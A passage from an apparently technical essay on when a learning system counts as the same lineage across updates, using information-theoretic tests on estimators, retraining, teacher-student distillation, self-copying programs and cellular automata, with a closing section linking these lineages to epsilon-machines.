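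Small updates usually pass this test. For example, a learner might watch coin tosses, store the count k of heads, and after n tosses predict heads with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). If someone adds 5 to k, the count will stay 5 too high indefinitely, even though after 1,000 tosses this changes the prediction by only 0.005.

Another learner might store its estimate of the bias and move it one per cent of the way towards each new toss. A perturbation to the estimate then shrinks by one per cent per update and halves about every 69 updates. It would remain recoverable with unlimited precision, but a computer rounds its numbers, so about one bit is lost with each halving, or about ten bits after 690 updates. At a threshold of ten bits, this learner is a lineage over a few hundred updates but not over several thousand, like the ship with standard planks.

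Whether an update passes the test doesn't depend on how much it changes the machine. Retraining from scratch fails because the trainer overwrites the old parameters with starting values that don't depend on them, so changing the old parameters beforehand wouldn't change the result. It fails even if the same data and random numbers happen to reproduce the old parameters exactly, because the machine is unchanged but nothing has passed from the old parameters to the new ones. Conversely, an update that replaces a coin's bias p with 1 − p loses no information, even when it turns 0.01 into 0.99.

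Whether a change persists depends on which part of the learner one perturbs. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, makes a similar distinction within objects that reproduce. Offspring inherit changes to the object's code, but not changes to the machinery that reads it, because their own machinery is built afresh from the code. Similarly, a program that retrains itself from scratch may keep its training script, in which case changes to the script survive the retraining but changes to the parameters don't.

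A student that learns from a teacher's output lies between these cases. Suppose the teacher has m bits of parameters and the student receives only N binary symbols from it. There are 2ᴺ possible samples, so changes to the teacher can produce at most 2ᴺ different students. At most N bits of the teacher's parameters can therefore pass to the student, and on average at least m − N bits are missing. If the teacher has 10,000 bits of parameters and the sample has 1,000 symbols, the student is not a continuation of the teacher at any threshold much below 9,000 bits.

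Usually far less information passes. In structural drift, a student that recovers the two states of the Golden Mean Process from 1,000 symbols estimates p from the number of 0s. That number is at most 500, and the estimate can take only about 1,000 values, so it can carry at most about 10 bits of information about p.

The test gives the same result for the laboratory that runs ten generations on one computer as for the one that uses ten. In both, only the sample survives from one generation to the next. If the models are large and the threshold is low, the test finds ten learners in each laboratory, although most people would say the first had only one. The test distinguishes both from a laboratory that copies a model's parameters exactly. A copy inherits every earlier change to the original, but later changes to one don't affect the other, so copying is a fission.

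It is practical, on a small scale, to intervene on a program and replay its run. Van der Wijngaart (2024), in *Which Structures Carry Information?*, did this in a simulator where programs copy themselves and mutate. When the researcher replaced a newborn program's memory content with that of a different program and replayed the run, the time to its first division matched the inserted content in 4,135 of 4,314 cases. With new random seeds, it matched in 96.2 per cent of 30,422 cases. These swaps show that inherited content affects what a program does, but they don't test whether a program remains the same individual when its content changes.

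A large neural network would pose another difficulty, because nearly all possible settings of its parameters are noise. The definition of transmission covers at least three quarters of all possible contents, so it would mostly concern what training does to noise. Someone interested in a particular network would want to know what training does to small changes in its actual parameters. A test with small changes would be more informative, but Doubrovinski's theorems wouldn't apply to it directly.

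### What the theory can't settle or compute

The restriction to deterministic systems matters less for computers than for the processes of computational mechanics. A training run whose data and random numbers are recorded is deterministic, so the theory can in principle describe it. The theory can describe a random process only if one fixes its random choices beforehand and treats them as part of the background.

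No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every string, and data compression gives only upper limits. For transmission and separation, one can count responses instead, but a region of just 100 binary cells has about 10³⁰ possible contents. Doubrovinski avoids this problem for the parity rule by using algebra, which most rules don't allow. Counting can't replace K for measuring the information needed to specify a step or locate a descendant.

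The theory also doesn't determine the threshold k, and the three-quarters threshold is a convention. The constants c and c′ in the theorem depend on the programming language used to define K, and Doubrovinski doesn't calculate them. The theorem is informative for large squares, where q² far exceeds these constants, but for a small square the range from c to q² − c′ could be empty.

### Lineages and epsilon-machines

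No published work appears to have joined these lineages to epsilon-machines. Doubrovinski's paper on individuality cites nothing from computational mechanics.

Informational closure is the nearest connection between nC and epsilon-machines. If nC is zero at every step, knowing the environment never improves a prediction of the system's future made from the system's own state. The system is then informationally closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense, so their results about epsilon-machines can apply to it. This connection holds only for stationary processes with a fixed division between system and environment, so it doesn't cover a learner that moves, branches or is retrained.
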